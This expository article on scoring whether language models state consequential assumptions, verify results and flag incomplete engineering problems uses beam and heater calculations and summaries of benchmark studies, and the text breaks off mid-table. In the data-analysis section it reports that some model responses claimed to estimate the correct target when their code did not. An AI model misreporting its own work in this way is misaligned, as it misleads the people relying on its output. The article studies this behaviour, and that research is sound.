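# Measuring whether language models state assumptions, check results and flag incomplete engineering problems

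## Why a correct final answer is not enough in engineering

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions in ordinary language. Engineers and engineering students use them to draft calculations, compare designs and diagnose faults. Researchers test how well the models do this work using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a method for scoring the answers. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) point out that most engineering benchmarks grade only the final answer. Their own benchmark, *EngTrace*, also examines the working.

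Grading only the final answer is a poor guide to whether anyone could use that answer, although it suits an examination in which the examiner has supplied every number and only one result is right. An engineer who receives a calculation from a colleague also wants to know what the colleague assumed, whether the colleague checked the result, and whether the job began with all the facts it needed. Language models can show the same three behaviours. A model states an assumption when it tells the reader about something the answer relies on that the problem did not give; an assumption it leaves unstated is called silent. It verifies its own work when it tests the result, for instance by checking the units or using a second method. It flags an underspecified problem when it reports that the question is clear but lacks information needed for a single answer. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026),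 in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, named all three together as things for educators to assess: "whether the response states assumptions, checks results, and flags underspecification".

### One beam, four answers

A typical short engineering problem is to choose a section for a 6 m simply supported steel beam that carries 10 kN/m. "Simply supported" means that the beam rests on a support at each end and both ends can rotate freely. The section is the shape and size of the beam's cross-section, which a designer picks from a catalogue.

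The load bends the beam most at the middle of the span, where the bending moment is

M = wL²/8 = 10 × 6² / 8 = 45 kNm.

The steel has to carry this moment without yielding. The highest stress in the beam equals M divided by the section modulus W, a property of the shape that the catalogue lists. If the steel yields at 275 MPa, a common structural grade, then

W = 45,000,000 N·mm / 275 N/mm² ≈ 164 cm³.

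In the European IPE range of I-shaped beams, the smallest section with that modulus is the IPE 200, which is 200 mm deep. A solution that stopped here would have correct arithmetic.

Structural codes, however, require designers to multiply loads by safety factors before checking strength. A worked example in *Steel Buildings in Europe*, a design guide from the Belgian steel information centre Infosteel, applies factors of 1.35 to permanent loads, such as the weight of the floor, and 1.50 to variable loads, such as people and furniture. It is unclear from the question whether the 10 kN/m already includes a factor. If it does not, and the whole load is variable, the moment rises to 67.5 kNm and the required modulus to 245 cm³.

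A beam can also be strong enough and still sag so far that the plaster beneath it cracks. The sag at mid-span is 5wL⁴/(384EI), where E is the stiffness of steel (210 GPa) and I is the second moment of area, which measures how well the shape resists bending. Designers limit the sag to a fraction of the span. For a limit of span/n the formula rearranges to

I = 5nwL³/(384E),

which gives about 3,350 cm⁴ for span/250 and about 4,820 cm⁴ for span/360.

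| What the answer takes for granted | What the beam needs | Smallest IPE section |
|---|---|---|
| The load already includes its safety factor; sag does not matter | W ≈ 164 cm³ | IPE 200 |
| The load needs a factor of 1.5; sag does not matter | W ≈ 245 cm³ | IPE 220 |
| Sag may reach span/250 (24 mm) | I ≈ 3,350 cm⁴ | IPE 240 |
| Sag may reach span/360 (about 17 mm) | I ≈ 4,820 cm⁴ | IPE 270 |

The last beam weighs about 60% more per metre than the first, and the question gives no basis for choosing between them. The solver can't just look up the right deflection limit, because it depends on what the beam is for and is partly someone else's decision. The Hong Kong Buildings Department's steel code allows span/200 for an ordinary beam but only span/360 for one that carries plaster or another brittle finish, and it applies both limits to the imposed load alone. If 6 of the 10 kN/m were imposed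 load, span/360 would require roughly 2,890 cm⁴ instead of 4,820. The French floor limits that Infosteel tabulates range from span/200 to span/500, depending on use, finish and which part of the deflection the designer is checking, and they apply unless the client agrees otherwise. New Steel Construction's *Eurocode design factors and limits*, an article on the then draft British annex to the European code, quotes a similar rule that designers should set these criteria for each project and agree them with the client.

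All four rows also depend on the assumption that something, usually the floor, stops the top of the beam from moving sideways. Without that restraint, a slender I-section can twist and buckle well before the steel yields. The Infosteel example includes a buckling calculation because its beam is held sideways only at its supports. Over a 6 m span with no restraint between the supports, the European buckling rules leave the IPE 270, the heaviest beam in the table, with roughly half its bending strength, slightly less than the 67.5 kNm it may have to carry.

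Other gaps in the question matter less. It gives no steel grade, and a 355 MPa steel would cut the factored requirement from 245 to 190 cm³. But all structural steels have nearly the same stiffness, so a stronger grade would not allow a smaller beam where the sag limit decides the choice. The beam's own weight adds less than 4% to the load, which the IPE 270 can carry. An assumption is consequential when its plausible alternatives would change the result or the decision. The safety factor, the sag limit and the sideways restraint are consequential here, but the steel grade may well not be.

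A few quick checks would expose the most likely mistakes in the calculation. Each support carries half the load, 30 kN, so the moment at mid-span can be found without the remembered formula, as 30 × 3 − (10 × 3) × 1.5 = 45 kNm. A solver who had written wL²/12, which applies to a beam with its ends held rigid, would have found 30 kNm and would notice the conflict. A unit check would show that 45 divided by 275 gives 0.164 thousandths of a cubic metre, and a solver who read the result as cubic metres would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The most useful check is to put the chosen beam back into the sag formula. The IPE 220, chosen for strength, sags 29 mm, or about span/207, and so fails both sag limits in the table.

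None of these checks would reveal that the 10 kN/m load lacked its safety factor, because they test the calculation, which follows correctly from the assumption. A sentence in the answer such as "I take the load as already factored" could reveal the error, because a reader who knows where the load came from can correct the assumption. Stating assumptions and checking results are therefore separate safeguards, and a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

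### Why engineers record assumptions and checks

Engineers held this view long before language models existed. NQA-1, the American quality standard for nuclear facilities, requires a design analysis to be detailed enough for a technically qualified person to verify it "without recourse to the originator", as quoted in a comparison of the standard's editions by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy. The record must state the analysis's purpose, its inputs and their sources, and its assumptions, and must mark any assumption that still needs to be verified as the design proceeds. For the beam, the engineer would write down "top flange held by the floor" and mark it for confirmation once the floor design exists.

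The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-54* (1984), which reported the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design inspection findings to plant owners, shows what happens without such a record. Designers at one plant had judged that the openings in certain structural walls were too small to alter the distribution of forces, but inspectors found no evidence of how they had reached that judgment. The inspections also found that the pressure settings that protect a feedwater pump were based on an informal handwritten sketch, which left out factors affecting those settings. Calculations for a water storage tank contained many assumptions with no justification. The commission added that the problem was mainly missing or outdated calculations, not the designs themselves. A later calculation did support the pump settings. The answers may have been right, but no one could tell until someone redid the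 work.

Professional rules also limit how far engineers can rely on checking their own calculations. NQA-1 requires design verification by competent people other than the original designers. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, which licenses engineers in British Columbia, is somewhat more permissive. Its *Guide to the Standard for Documented Checks of Engineering and Geoscience Work* (2023) requires documented checks of calculations and input data, including design assumptions. Engineers can rely on self-checking alone for routine work, but not where the work is complex, uses innovative methods, carries too high a risk or falls under the province's rule on independent review of structural designs. Even when a second person will check the work, the engineer must check it first. By this standard, a model's check of its own answer is a minimum and cannot replace the independent reviewer.

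### What a score for the final answer leaves out

If the benchmark's author had written the answer key assuming, without saying so, that the load was factored and sag could be ignored, scoring only the final answer would mark the IPE 200 correct and the IPE 270 wrong, however carefully the second solver had explained the choice.

Benchmark builders avoid this by supplying every fact, but even then a correct final answer can hide calculation errors. Gull and colleagues wrote 150 problem templates across five branches of engineering. Each template generates a problem and a full worked solution with the exact value of every intermediate quantity. Eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each answered 2,250 problems. The five best were nearly tied on final answers, scoring between 0.97 and 0.99 out of 1. A program then recomputed the arithmetic the models showed. Depending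 on the model, between 0.6% and 23.2% of correct answers contained at least one calculation whose result did not follow from its own numbers. A domain expert reviewed 189 of the flagged calculations and confirmed that 171 were real errors.

These rates are not a ranking of the models' reasoning, because a model that writes out more arithmetic gives the program more to flag, and many of the slips are small rounding errors. Gull and colleagues also planted 60 errors of principle in sound solutions, each misstating a rule, criterion or formula while leaving every digit unchanged. The automatic numerical checks caught none of them, and the four language models used as graders labelled at most about a third as errors. A reader who copied the misstated rule into the next job would have no warning. Answer-only scoring also gives no credit for partly correct work. Solutions with wrong final answers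 from the four weakest models still contained 46% to 59% of the expected intermediate quantities, against at most 17.5% by chance.

All of these problems were complete and solvable, because the templates had to compute their solutions. Such a benchmark cannot test whether a model would notice a missing fact. Yang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, makes the related point that accuracy does not measure whether a model rejects a problem with no possible solution.

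### The vocabulary of scoring

An answer key alone is not enough to score the three behaviours, so researchers usually use a rubric, a written set of criteria for grading an answer. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), by Syed Wasiq and colleagues, tests models that read both diagrams and text, and has a rubric specifically for assumptions. The rubric deducts 2 points for omitting a minor assumption that doesn't affect the mathematics, 4 for omitting one that the chosen equations require, 7 for making an assumption that contradicts the given data, and 10 for making one that leads to completely wrong physics, such as neglecting viscosity in a flow that viscosity dominates.

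A reference answer is a solution that the benchmark's builders accept as correct and give to the grader for comparison. It may be a single number or a full derivation. The grader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's answer. In *EngTrace*, a program does most of the comparison. A model judge assesses only the intermediate quantities that the program could not find, which make up 11% to 24% of all intermediate quantities, depending on the model tested.

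Whoever does the grading, a second grader may disagree, and researchers report how often. Raw percentage agreement flatters the graders when one verdict is much commoner than the other, because two people who almost always tick "yes" will agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each grader uses each category. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two graders decide whether each of 100 answers states its load assumption, and they agree on 90. If each said "yes" to 50 answers, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each said "yes" to 90, chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44, although the graders still agree on 90 answers.

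When experts reviewed the electrical engineering templates for *EngTrace*, they approved them in 85 of 90 decisions. Their agreement was 90%, but their kappa, calculated with a version for more than two graders, was only 0.365. In a separate exercise, the experts labelled some model responses twice, and their first and second labels matched with a Cohen's kappa of 0.828. A low kappa may therefore mean that graders disagree or that nearly all the cases fall into one category, which can happen with behaviours that models show almost always or almost never.

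For numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, researchers use the intraclass correlation (ICC). In its simplest form, it is the variance between answers divided by the total variance, which also includes differences between graders and random error. It is near 1 when scores differ because the answers differ, and near 0 when they differ mostly because of who graded them. The ICC has several versions, which can give different results. Suppose one grader gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter grader gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The version that measures consistency is exactly 1, since both graders put the answers in the same order with the same gaps. The version that measures absolute agreement is 0.77, because the stricter grader's marks are always a point lower. The consistency version may be enough for comparing two models that both graders have marked, but absolute agreement is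 relevant when an answer has to reach a fixed pass mark.

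## What counts as stating an assumption

Suppose an answer to the beam problem lists five entries under the heading "Assumptions": the span is 6 m; the steel yields at 275 MPa; shear deflection, a small extra sag that the usual formula leaves out, is negligible; the floor stops the top of the beam from moving sideways; and a qualified engineer should review the design. A grader who counted entries would credit the answer with five assumptions, but the entry about the span only repeats the question, and the advice about a qualified engineer would suit almost any engineering answer.

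### Five entries in one list

The span is a given fact because the problem supplied it. Repeating it may show that the model read the question correctly, but it gives the reader no new information about what the answer relies on. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, similarly requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. Given facts and assumptions are harder to separate when an answer interprets a given number. "The load is 10 kN/m" only repeats the question, but "The 10 kN/m already includes its safety factor" should count as a stated assumption, even though it contains no new number, because the question didn't specify whether the factor was included.

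The 275 MPa is a default value, a common figure that fills a gap. Stating it lets readers replace it with their own value. The phrase "assuming standard conditions" often doesn't, because standards bodies and industries set the standard temperature for gases anywhere from 0 °C to 25 °C. A cubic metre of air at atmospheric pressure weighs about 1.29 kg at 0 °C and 1.18 kg at 25 °C, a difference of 9%. If the working shows a density of 1.18 kg/m³, a reader can tell which standard the answer used, and credit is reasonable. If the answer contains only the phrase and a final flow rate, the reader knows it used a default but not which one, and a grader should treat the assumption as silent.

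Neglecting shear deflection is a modelling simplification that leaves out part of how real beams behave to keep the calculation manageable. Simplifications can also be wrong. In a pilot for *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, a model judge sorted the errors in an older Gemini model's solutions, and the researchers inspected the results. In heat and mass transfer, they counted 31 wrong or unjustified assumptions. A typical mistake was to confuse steady conditions, in which temperatures have stopped changing, with transient ones, in which they are still changing.

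An answer may also state a simplification that it doesn't make. For example, it might include the sentence "I neglect the beam's own weight" but use 10.35 kN/m in the calculation, which includes that weight. The sentence should earn no credit. It is worse than stating no assumption, because a careful reader might add the weight a second time.

The answer is valid only if the floor restrains the beam. No number in the calculation represents this condition, yet the beam may be too weak without it. Someone with the floor drawings can check whether it holds. Conditions that leave unfinished work to the reader need more care. "Provided the beam passes a buckling check" at least names the remaining check, whereas "provided the design meets all applicable codes" is too broad to identify any particular check. A model can also state a condition without testing it. *How Far Are We?* (Liu, Huang and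 colleagues, 2026) found that unchecked assumptions were the most common failing at the assumptions stage of models' answers to mathematical modelling contests.

Advice to consult a qualified engineer is a general disclaimer. One way to recognise a general disclaimer is to check whether it would fit equally well in an answer to a different problem, such as choosing a pump. "This is a preliminary design" would fit, but adding "that ignores sag" makes the sentence specific to the beam and discloses one of its consequential assumptions.

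### Why only consequential assumptions should count

A grader can't ask for a complete list of assumptions, because nobody could write one. The beam calculation also assumes that the steel has no cracks, the beam is straight, the supports will not settle and no lorry will hit it. A rubric that rewarded completeness would mostly reward longer answers. Under the penalties in *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?*, for instance, five omissions that don't affect the mathematics could lower a score as much as one assumption that gets the physics completely wrong.

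Scoring only consequential assumptions makes more sense. Environmental modellers have worked this way for years. PBL's *Goals and use*, a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, describes a method for chains of models in which analysts must make many assumptions to fit the output of one model to the input of the next. The analysts identify the assumptions, rank them by priority, and examine how important and how strong they are. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*, by Kloprogge, Van der Sluijs and Petersen, applies such a method to two published indicators, one of which is deaths and emergency hospital admissions due to ozone, and lists "weak links" in the calculations.

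One argument for the longer list is that the American nuclear standard requires a design record that another engineer can verify alone. Another is that an assumption that is harmless today may matter when somebody reuses the calculation for another job. But a benchmark problem normally has one defined use, and a rubric can leave minor assumptions unrewarded without forbidding them. Where reuse is likely, the rubric's writer can consider a wider range of alternatives.

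A sensitivity calculation shows which assumptions are consequential. Suppose a householder asks whether a 3 kW immersion heater, an electric element inside a hot-water tank, can bring 200 litres of water to 60 °C during a four-hour period of cheap electricity. The heating time is

t = mcΔT / P,

where m is the mass of water (200 kg), c is the heat that warms 1 kg by one degree (4.18 kJ), ΔT is the temperature rise and P is the heater's power. If the water starts at 15 °C,

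t = 200 × 4.18 × 45 / 3 = 12,540 seconds, or 3.48 hours,

and the answer is yes. The next step is to replace one assumption at a time with a plausible alternative and repeat the calculation.

| The basic calculation assumes | Plausible alternative | Heating time | Ready in 4 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The water starts at 15 °C | It starts at 5 °C | 4.26 h | No |
| The tank loses no heat | A bare tank loses 20 W for each degree above its surroundings | 4.14 h | No |
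| Nobody uses hot water | Someone draws 40 litres near the end | 4.18 h | No |
| The heater receives its rated voltage | The voltage is 5% low | 3.86 h | Yes |
| Only the water needs heating | The 50 kg steel tank warms up too | 3.58 h | Yes |
| c is 4.18 kJ | c is 4.19 kJ | 3.49 h | Yes |

The bare tank needs a different formula, because it loses more heat as the water warms. If it loses k kilowatts per degree and the surroundings are at 15 °C, the time becomes

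t = (mc/k) ln[P / (P − kΔT)].

The starting temperature, the insulation and the use of hot water are consequential, since changing any one of them changes the answer from yes to no. The low voltage lengthens the heating by 11%, but the tank is still ready in time. Whether an assumption is consequential depends on the question as much as on the physics. If the householder had asked only for the heating time, and the grader allowed an error of 5%, the voltage would be consequential too. If the cheap period lasted six hours, none of the six changes would alter the answer by itself.

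Someone still has to decide which alternatives are plausible, and a person in a warm country may reasonably never consider water at 5 °C. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss combinations. Even a well-insulated tank loses a little heat, perhaps 2 W per degree, which alone would raise the time to 3.54 hours. The heat loss, the low voltage and the steel tank each leave the tank ready in time, but together they raise the time to 4.03 hours, which is too late. A rubric writer who finds that several assumptions each bring the result close to the limit should test them together.

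### Three measures

Once the consequential assumptions are known, a grader can measure three things:

- coverage = consequential assumptions stated ÷ consequential assumptions the answer relies on
- relevance = stated assumptions that are consequential ÷ all stated assumptions
- match = stated assumptions that the calculation follows ÷ all stated assumptions

Coverage corresponds to recall in information retrieval, and relevance corresponds to precision. If an answer states no assumptions, coverage is zero, and relevance and match are undefined.

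Suppose a model answers the heater question with four stated assumptions: the specific heat is 4.18 kJ, the water starts at 10 °C, the tank loses no heat, and the heater receives its rated voltage. It then uses a temperature rise of 45 degrees in its calculation, gets 3.48 hours and answers yes. Starting at 10 °C would require a rise of 50 degrees, so the calculation follows three of the four assumptions, and match is 0.75. Two of the four, the starting temperature and the heat loss, are consequential, so relevance is 0.50.

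Coverage depends on whether the grader counts a stated assumption that the calculation contradicts. The answer's wording covers two of the three consequential assumptions and misses the use of hot water. But the calculation assumes a start at 15 °C, which the answer never mentions. A contradicted statement should not count, so coverage is one in three.

The mismatch could do harm. A reader who knows that the water arrives at 5 °C might adjust the answer by adding the time for five more degrees, about 0.39 hours. The resulting 3.87 hours would suggest that the tank will be ready in time, but the correct figure is 4.26 hours.

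Reporting the three numbers separately is better than averaging them. An answer that listed the three consequential assumptions along with nine others, and whose calculation followed all twelve, would have perfect coverage and match but a relevance of only 0.25. An answer that stated only "the tank loses no heat" would have perfect relevance and match but a coverage of only one third.

### What models disclose in data analysis

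*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) measured something close to coverage and match, though in data analysis rather than physical engineering. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts how people will fare, so that an organisation can decide whom to help. In one of the three settings, a child-welfare hotline must choose which reported cases to investigate. Its records show whether each child was reported again within six months, but the families it investigated also received services such as counselling, which may have prevented another report. Code that learns from all the records therefore estimates the risk under past decisions, but the hotline needs to know the risk if it does not intervene. The same problem arises in the other two settings, healthcare and employment, where some patients joined a care-management programme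 and some jobseekers received training.

The code should estimate E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a person with recorded features X. It would be easy to estimate E[Y | X], the expected outcome in the records, instead. One correct procedure is to train only on people who received no intervention, but this requires two assumptions. The first, conditional ignorability, is that among people with the same recorded features, who received the intervention was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. The second, overlap, is that some people of every relevant kind went without the intervention. If caseworkers investigated the worst cases for reasons that the records omit, the procedure will underestimate the risk. Ignorability is therefore clearly consequential, and no one can confirm it from the records alone.

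Zhang and Coston wrote seven versions of each request. The first gave no hint about the problem. The next three described the problem in plain language, with increasing detail about the target, how the intervention affects outcomes and how the organisation will use the predictions. The fifth gave the target in mathematical notation and stated the ignorability assumption. The sixth, the procedure prompt, told the model to train only on people who did not receive the intervention. The seventh combined the mathematical target, the assumption and the procedure. Each model answered each version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them on child welfare, which produced 9,240 responses in total. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the code and explanation in each response without running the code, and one of the researchers scored samples by hand to check its scores.

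Without a hint, the six models that the researchers tested in August 2026 produced suitable code in none of the child-welfare or healthcare responses and in 20% of the employment ones. Five newer models, tested in September, did so in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. The procedure prompt raised the rate to at least 99% in every setting for both groups. But even with that prompt, the explanation named a key assumption in only 13 of 534 suitable responses from the earlier models (2.4%) and 95 of 450 from the newer ones (21.1%).

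The scoring was lenient because a response had to name only one assumption, even where the procedure needed several, but a vague mention of "confounding" did not count. The newer models' average combines very different results. In child welfare, Claude Opus 5.5 named an assumption in 29 of its 30 responses, while GPT-6 Sol named one in none of its responses.

The newer models could name these assumptions without being told them. They named an assumption far more often when given the shortest plain-language description, which meant they had to choose a procedure themselves. The following totals sum Zhang and Coston's counts for the individual models and include only responses whose procedure the researchers could score for assumptions.

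| Setting | Named an assumption when the prompt described the setting | Named an assumption when the prompt dictated the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 133 of 139 | 54 of 150 |
| Healthcare | 90 of 143 | 17 of 150 |
| Employment | 86 of 149 | 24 of 150 |

One possible explanation is that models treat a user's procedure, and the assumptions behind it, as settled. If the same happened in engineering, a user who asked for a beam size "using wL²/8" might be told less about the supports than one who only described the beam, but the study did not test this. When the prompt supplied both the procedure and the ignorability assumption, all 450 responses from the newer models named an assumption. This is much weaker evidence of disclosure, because the models could repeat the assumption from the prompt.

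Many responses also described the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. Without a hint, this happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses from the newer models, 60 of 150 in healthcare and 21 of 150 in employment. In 109 of these 167 responses, the explanation warned that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. The calculation was wrong for the purpose, but the explanation described it accurately, so a reader would not be misled and would know what to fix.

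A response is more dangerous if it claims to have solved the problem when it has not. The code in one response trained a model on both investigated and uninvestigated cases, yet the response claimed to rank children by their risk "if a case were not screened in". Zhang and Coston classed a response as misleading if it claimed without qualification to estimate the right target but had unsuitable code or misdescribed its code. With the plain-language prompts, 8.1% of responses from the earlier models and 0.15% from the newer ones were misleading.

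The figures on whether the explanation matches the code are less reliable than the figures on the code's suitability. In the main check on the newer models, the judge and the researcher agreed about suitability in 104 of 105 responses. They agreed about the match in 102 of 105, but only because nearly all the explanations were accurate. The judge marked every explanation as accurate, missing the three that the researcher had found to be wrong, so Cohen's kappa was zero.

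### Extracting silent assumptions from software

Measuring coverage requires a list of what an answer relies on, including unstated assumptions. A sensitivity calculation can test assumptions already on the list but cannot identify missing ones. Two projects have tried to extract assumptions automatically, though again in software rather than physical engineering.

*AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) starts from finished code. It defines an implicit assumption as one that the request did not state, that the code treats as true, and that has an alternative which would also satisfy the request but make the code behave differently. For example, a programmer may ask for a function that finds two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The code might return the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, and an empty list if no pair exists, although the request specified neither. The third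 condition resembles a test for consequence but is weaker, because a difference on a single permitted input is enough, whether or not the user would care.

Wu gives a language model both the request and the code, and prompts it to list every design decision that the request did not require, with a realistic alternative to each. The model writes each decision as a record with a description, a category, the alternatives and a severity. A separate program links each record to the lines of code that the decision governs, so that a developer can change one assumption and regenerate only those lines.

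The test used 180 programming tasks with 676 reference assumptions, between two and five per task. GPT-4o drafted the references, and two developers, one of them Wu, checked those for 30 tasks. Wu scored the results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. When a match needed only the right category, such as "error handling", a combination of two open models scored 0.816. A program that read only the code's comments scored 0.225. When the description also had to refer to the same decision as the reference, the combination's score fell to 0.662. All the models date from 2024, so current ones may well do better. The gap between the combination's two scores still matters to rubric designers, because noticing that some decision about errors exists is much easier than identifying the decision.

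Wu also tested the links between assumptions and code, which a grader would need to measure match. On the 109 assumptions the developers had verified, the standard method found the right lines of code 57% of the time. The best variant, which used a language model, reached 64%. Some extracted assumptions had no basis in the code. For example, one was that login tokens expire after an hour, but the code contained no expiry rule.

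Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, work at an earlier stage, on the written requirements for a program. They define the hidden assumptions of a requirement R as

A(R) = W(R) \ E(R),

which means everything a competent software architect would need to assume in order to implement R correctly, minus everything R states. They distinguish this from ambiguity, where the text has conflicting readings, and from vagueness, where it is imprecise.

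Their method has six steps. A small language model flags words that seem vague, such as "quickly" in "doctors can update patient records quickly". A larger model writes out the assumption behind each word, the risk if it is wrong and a question for the analyst. The small model sorts the assumptions into categories such as performance and security, and the larger one suggests answers to the questions. The analyst picks or edits an answer, and a program replaces the vague word in the requirement with it.

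Singh and colleagues built a collection of 312 requirements with 847 hidden assumptions, using a language model in the annotation. Annotators agreed on whether an assumption was present with a kappa of 0.74. On held-out test data, the method reached an F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a vague-keyword search and 0.62 for a language model given a plain instruction. The scoring counted a predicted assumption as correct if its wording overlapped sufficiently with a reference assumption. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this can reject a correct assumption that is worded differently. It could also accept "the update takes under 2 seconds" where the reference has 200 milliseconds, a difference that may decide an engineering design.

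The method also fits its own definition poorly, because it defines hidden assumptions as absent from the text but starts its search from words that are present. The cut-off for flagging a word is 60% of the highest score in the same sentence, so the method always flags at least one word, even in a requirement with nothing missing. Assumptions that no word in the text represents are harder to find. In the beam question, for example, the choice of beam depends on whether there is a floor, but the question doesn't mention a floor and contains no vague adjective.

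## What counts as checking a result

An answer can state every consequential assumption and still be wrong because of a mistake in the calculation. Take the immersion heater again, with the bare tank. The correct heating time of 4.14 hours, slightly over the limit of four, comes from an energy balance, in which the heater's power minus the heat loss equals the rate at which the water stores heat:

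mc dT/dt = P − k(T − T₀).

Here T is the water temperature and T₀ is that of the surroundings, 15 °C. Suppose a model writes a plus sign in place of the minus. The rest of its algebra is faultless, so it gets

t = (mc/k) ln[(P + kΔT) / P] = 3.05 hours

and answers that the tank will be ready in time.

### Six checks on one wrong answer

This formula passes a unit check. Since mc is in kilojoules per degree and k is in kilowatts per degree, mc/k is in seconds, and the logarithm contains a ratio of two powers, which has no units. The check would reveal a missing specific heat or a k given in watts per degree instead of kilowatts per degree, but it can't reveal a wrong sign, numerical factor or input value.

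An order-of-magnitude check compares the result with a rough estimate. A 3 kW kettle boils a litre of cold water in about two minutes. The tank holds 200 times as much water and raises its temperature about half as far, so it should take roughly 200 minutes, or 3.3 hours. This estimate would rule out an answer of 3 minutes or 300 hours, but it is too rough to distinguish 3.05 hours from 4.14, and the householder's decision depends on that difference.

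A limiting case sets some quantity to an extreme at which the answer is already known. With no heat loss, the time should be 3.48 hours, and both the right and the wrong formula give that. If the loss at 60 °C grows until it equals the heater's 3 kW, the water should never quite reach 60 °C. The right formula then gives an infinite time, but the wrong one gives 2.41 hours, which reveals the error. An infinitely large tank takes infinitely long under either formula, so that limit can't distinguish them. *Sensemaking of physics equations* (2026) has a similar example, an object falling against drag. Letting gravity grow without limit gives an infinite final speed, which is plausible but reveals little, and learners often choose cases like this. A unit check involves almost no choice, but the usefulness of a limiting case depends on which limit is chosen. A rubric item worded "checks a limiting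 case" would give all three heating limits the same credit, although only the second exposes the error.

Substitution means putting the result back into the equations. If the model substitutes 3.05 hours into its own faulty energy balance, the two sides agree, because the model solved that equation correctly. The check becomes useful when the model tests the result against the principle behind the equation. The water can't gain more heat than the heater supplies, but in 3.05 hours a 3 kW heater supplies only about 32,900 kJ of the 37,620 kJ the water needs.

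One way to check a result is to calculate it again by an independent method. On average the water is about 22.5 degrees above its surroundings, so at 20 W per degree the tank loses about 0.45 kW, which leaves 2.55 kW for heating. Dividing 37,620 kJ by 2.55 kW gives 4.10 hours, which conflicts with the original result of 3.05 hours. But both methods use the same inputs, so comparing them would not expose a wrong starting temperature.

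Comparing the result with the four-hour design limit gives false reassurance, because 3.05 hours passes. That comparison assumes the calculation is right and tests only whether the design is acceptable. A physical limit is a better check on the calculation, because a tank that loses heat can't warm up in less than the 3.48 hours it would take without losses. The limit has to be precise when the margin is small. In one flawed problem from *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), a beam has a stated load factor of 2.39033, although it collapses at 2.387946. Both round to 2.39 at two decimal places, so comparing the rounded values wouldn't show the flaw.

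Graders can also run these checks themselves. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* uses a model judge prompted to look for impossible signs, unreasonable magnitudes and violations of conservation laws anywhere in a solution, with heavy penalties to the overall score. This tests whether the answer is physically possible, but not whether the model that wrote it did any checking.

### Announcing a check and acting on it

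| What the heater answer contains | What the model has done |
|---|---|
| "I have verified this result." | Announced a check |
| "mc/k is in seconds, as it should be." | Performed a check that cannot reveal the sign error |
| "The heater supplies 32,900 kJ but the water needs 37,620 kJ." | Performed a check that reveals the error |
| "So the sign of the heat loss is wrong. The time is 4.14 hours, and the tank will not be ready." | Acted on the result |

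A grader can separate the first row from the others by looking for the working for the check itself. Separating the second from the third is harder, because the grader has to know which mistakes are likely on that problem. Models can also fail at the last step. Yang found that some ran a revealing check on a mechanics problem but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Answers that were correct from the start provide no evidence about this step, because the model had nothing to fix.

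### How often checks change the result

Most of the evidence on how often models check their work comes from mathematics. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied four open reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer: Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They used problems from AIME24, AIME25, AMC23 and the easier MATH500, split the models' working into steps at line breaks, and had GPT-5 label each step. A step counted as reflective if it explicitly monitored, evaluated or revised the model's own reasoning. Reflective steps often made up a third or more of the working. GPT-5 then divided them into "rethinks", which change the strategy, and "rechecks", which test an earlier result.

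For Qwen3-8B, about 40% to 58% of reflective steps were rechecks, depending on the problem set. About 85% to 95% of the rechecks were confirmatory, meaning that they left the result unchanged. In the rest, called corrective, the model found an error and changed the result.

GPT-5's labels are fairly reliable. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The expert labelled 428 of 482 rechecks (89%) as confirmatory and the other 54 as corrective. GPT-5 also labelled 47 of those 54 as corrective, and declined to classify five of the remaining seven.

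The confirmatory category covers more than rechecks that confirmed a correct result. Long and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to label a recheck unsuccessful if the earlier result was right, or if the recheck missed a real error, tested the wrong thing or introduced a new error. A high confirmatory share could therefore mean that the models were usually right, that their checks were poor, or a mix of the two.

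*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in eight reasoning models by examining what each model wrote after its first complete answer. More than 90% of these later passages left the answer unchanged, including those that repeated a wrong answer. Passages that corrected a wrong answer were mostly under 2% of the total. Together, the later passages took up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

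### What a check that finds nothing is worth

It is tempting to conclude that the confirmatory checks are useless. But the same was true of most smoke alarm tests last year, and nobody infers that the tests were pointless. A check that finds nothing can still give good reason to trust the result. How good depends on how often results are wrong to begin with and how often the check catches a wrong one. If p is the share of results that are wrong, d is the share of wrong results that the check catches, and the check raises no false alarms, then the probability that a result is wrong after passing is

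p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Two invented solvers show how much this can vary. Each produces 100 results and checks them all.

| | Careful solver, good check | Poor solver, weak check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results before checking | 10 | 80 |
| Share of wrong results caught | 80% | 10% |
| Checks that find an error | 8 | 8 |
| Checks that find nothing | 92 | 92 |
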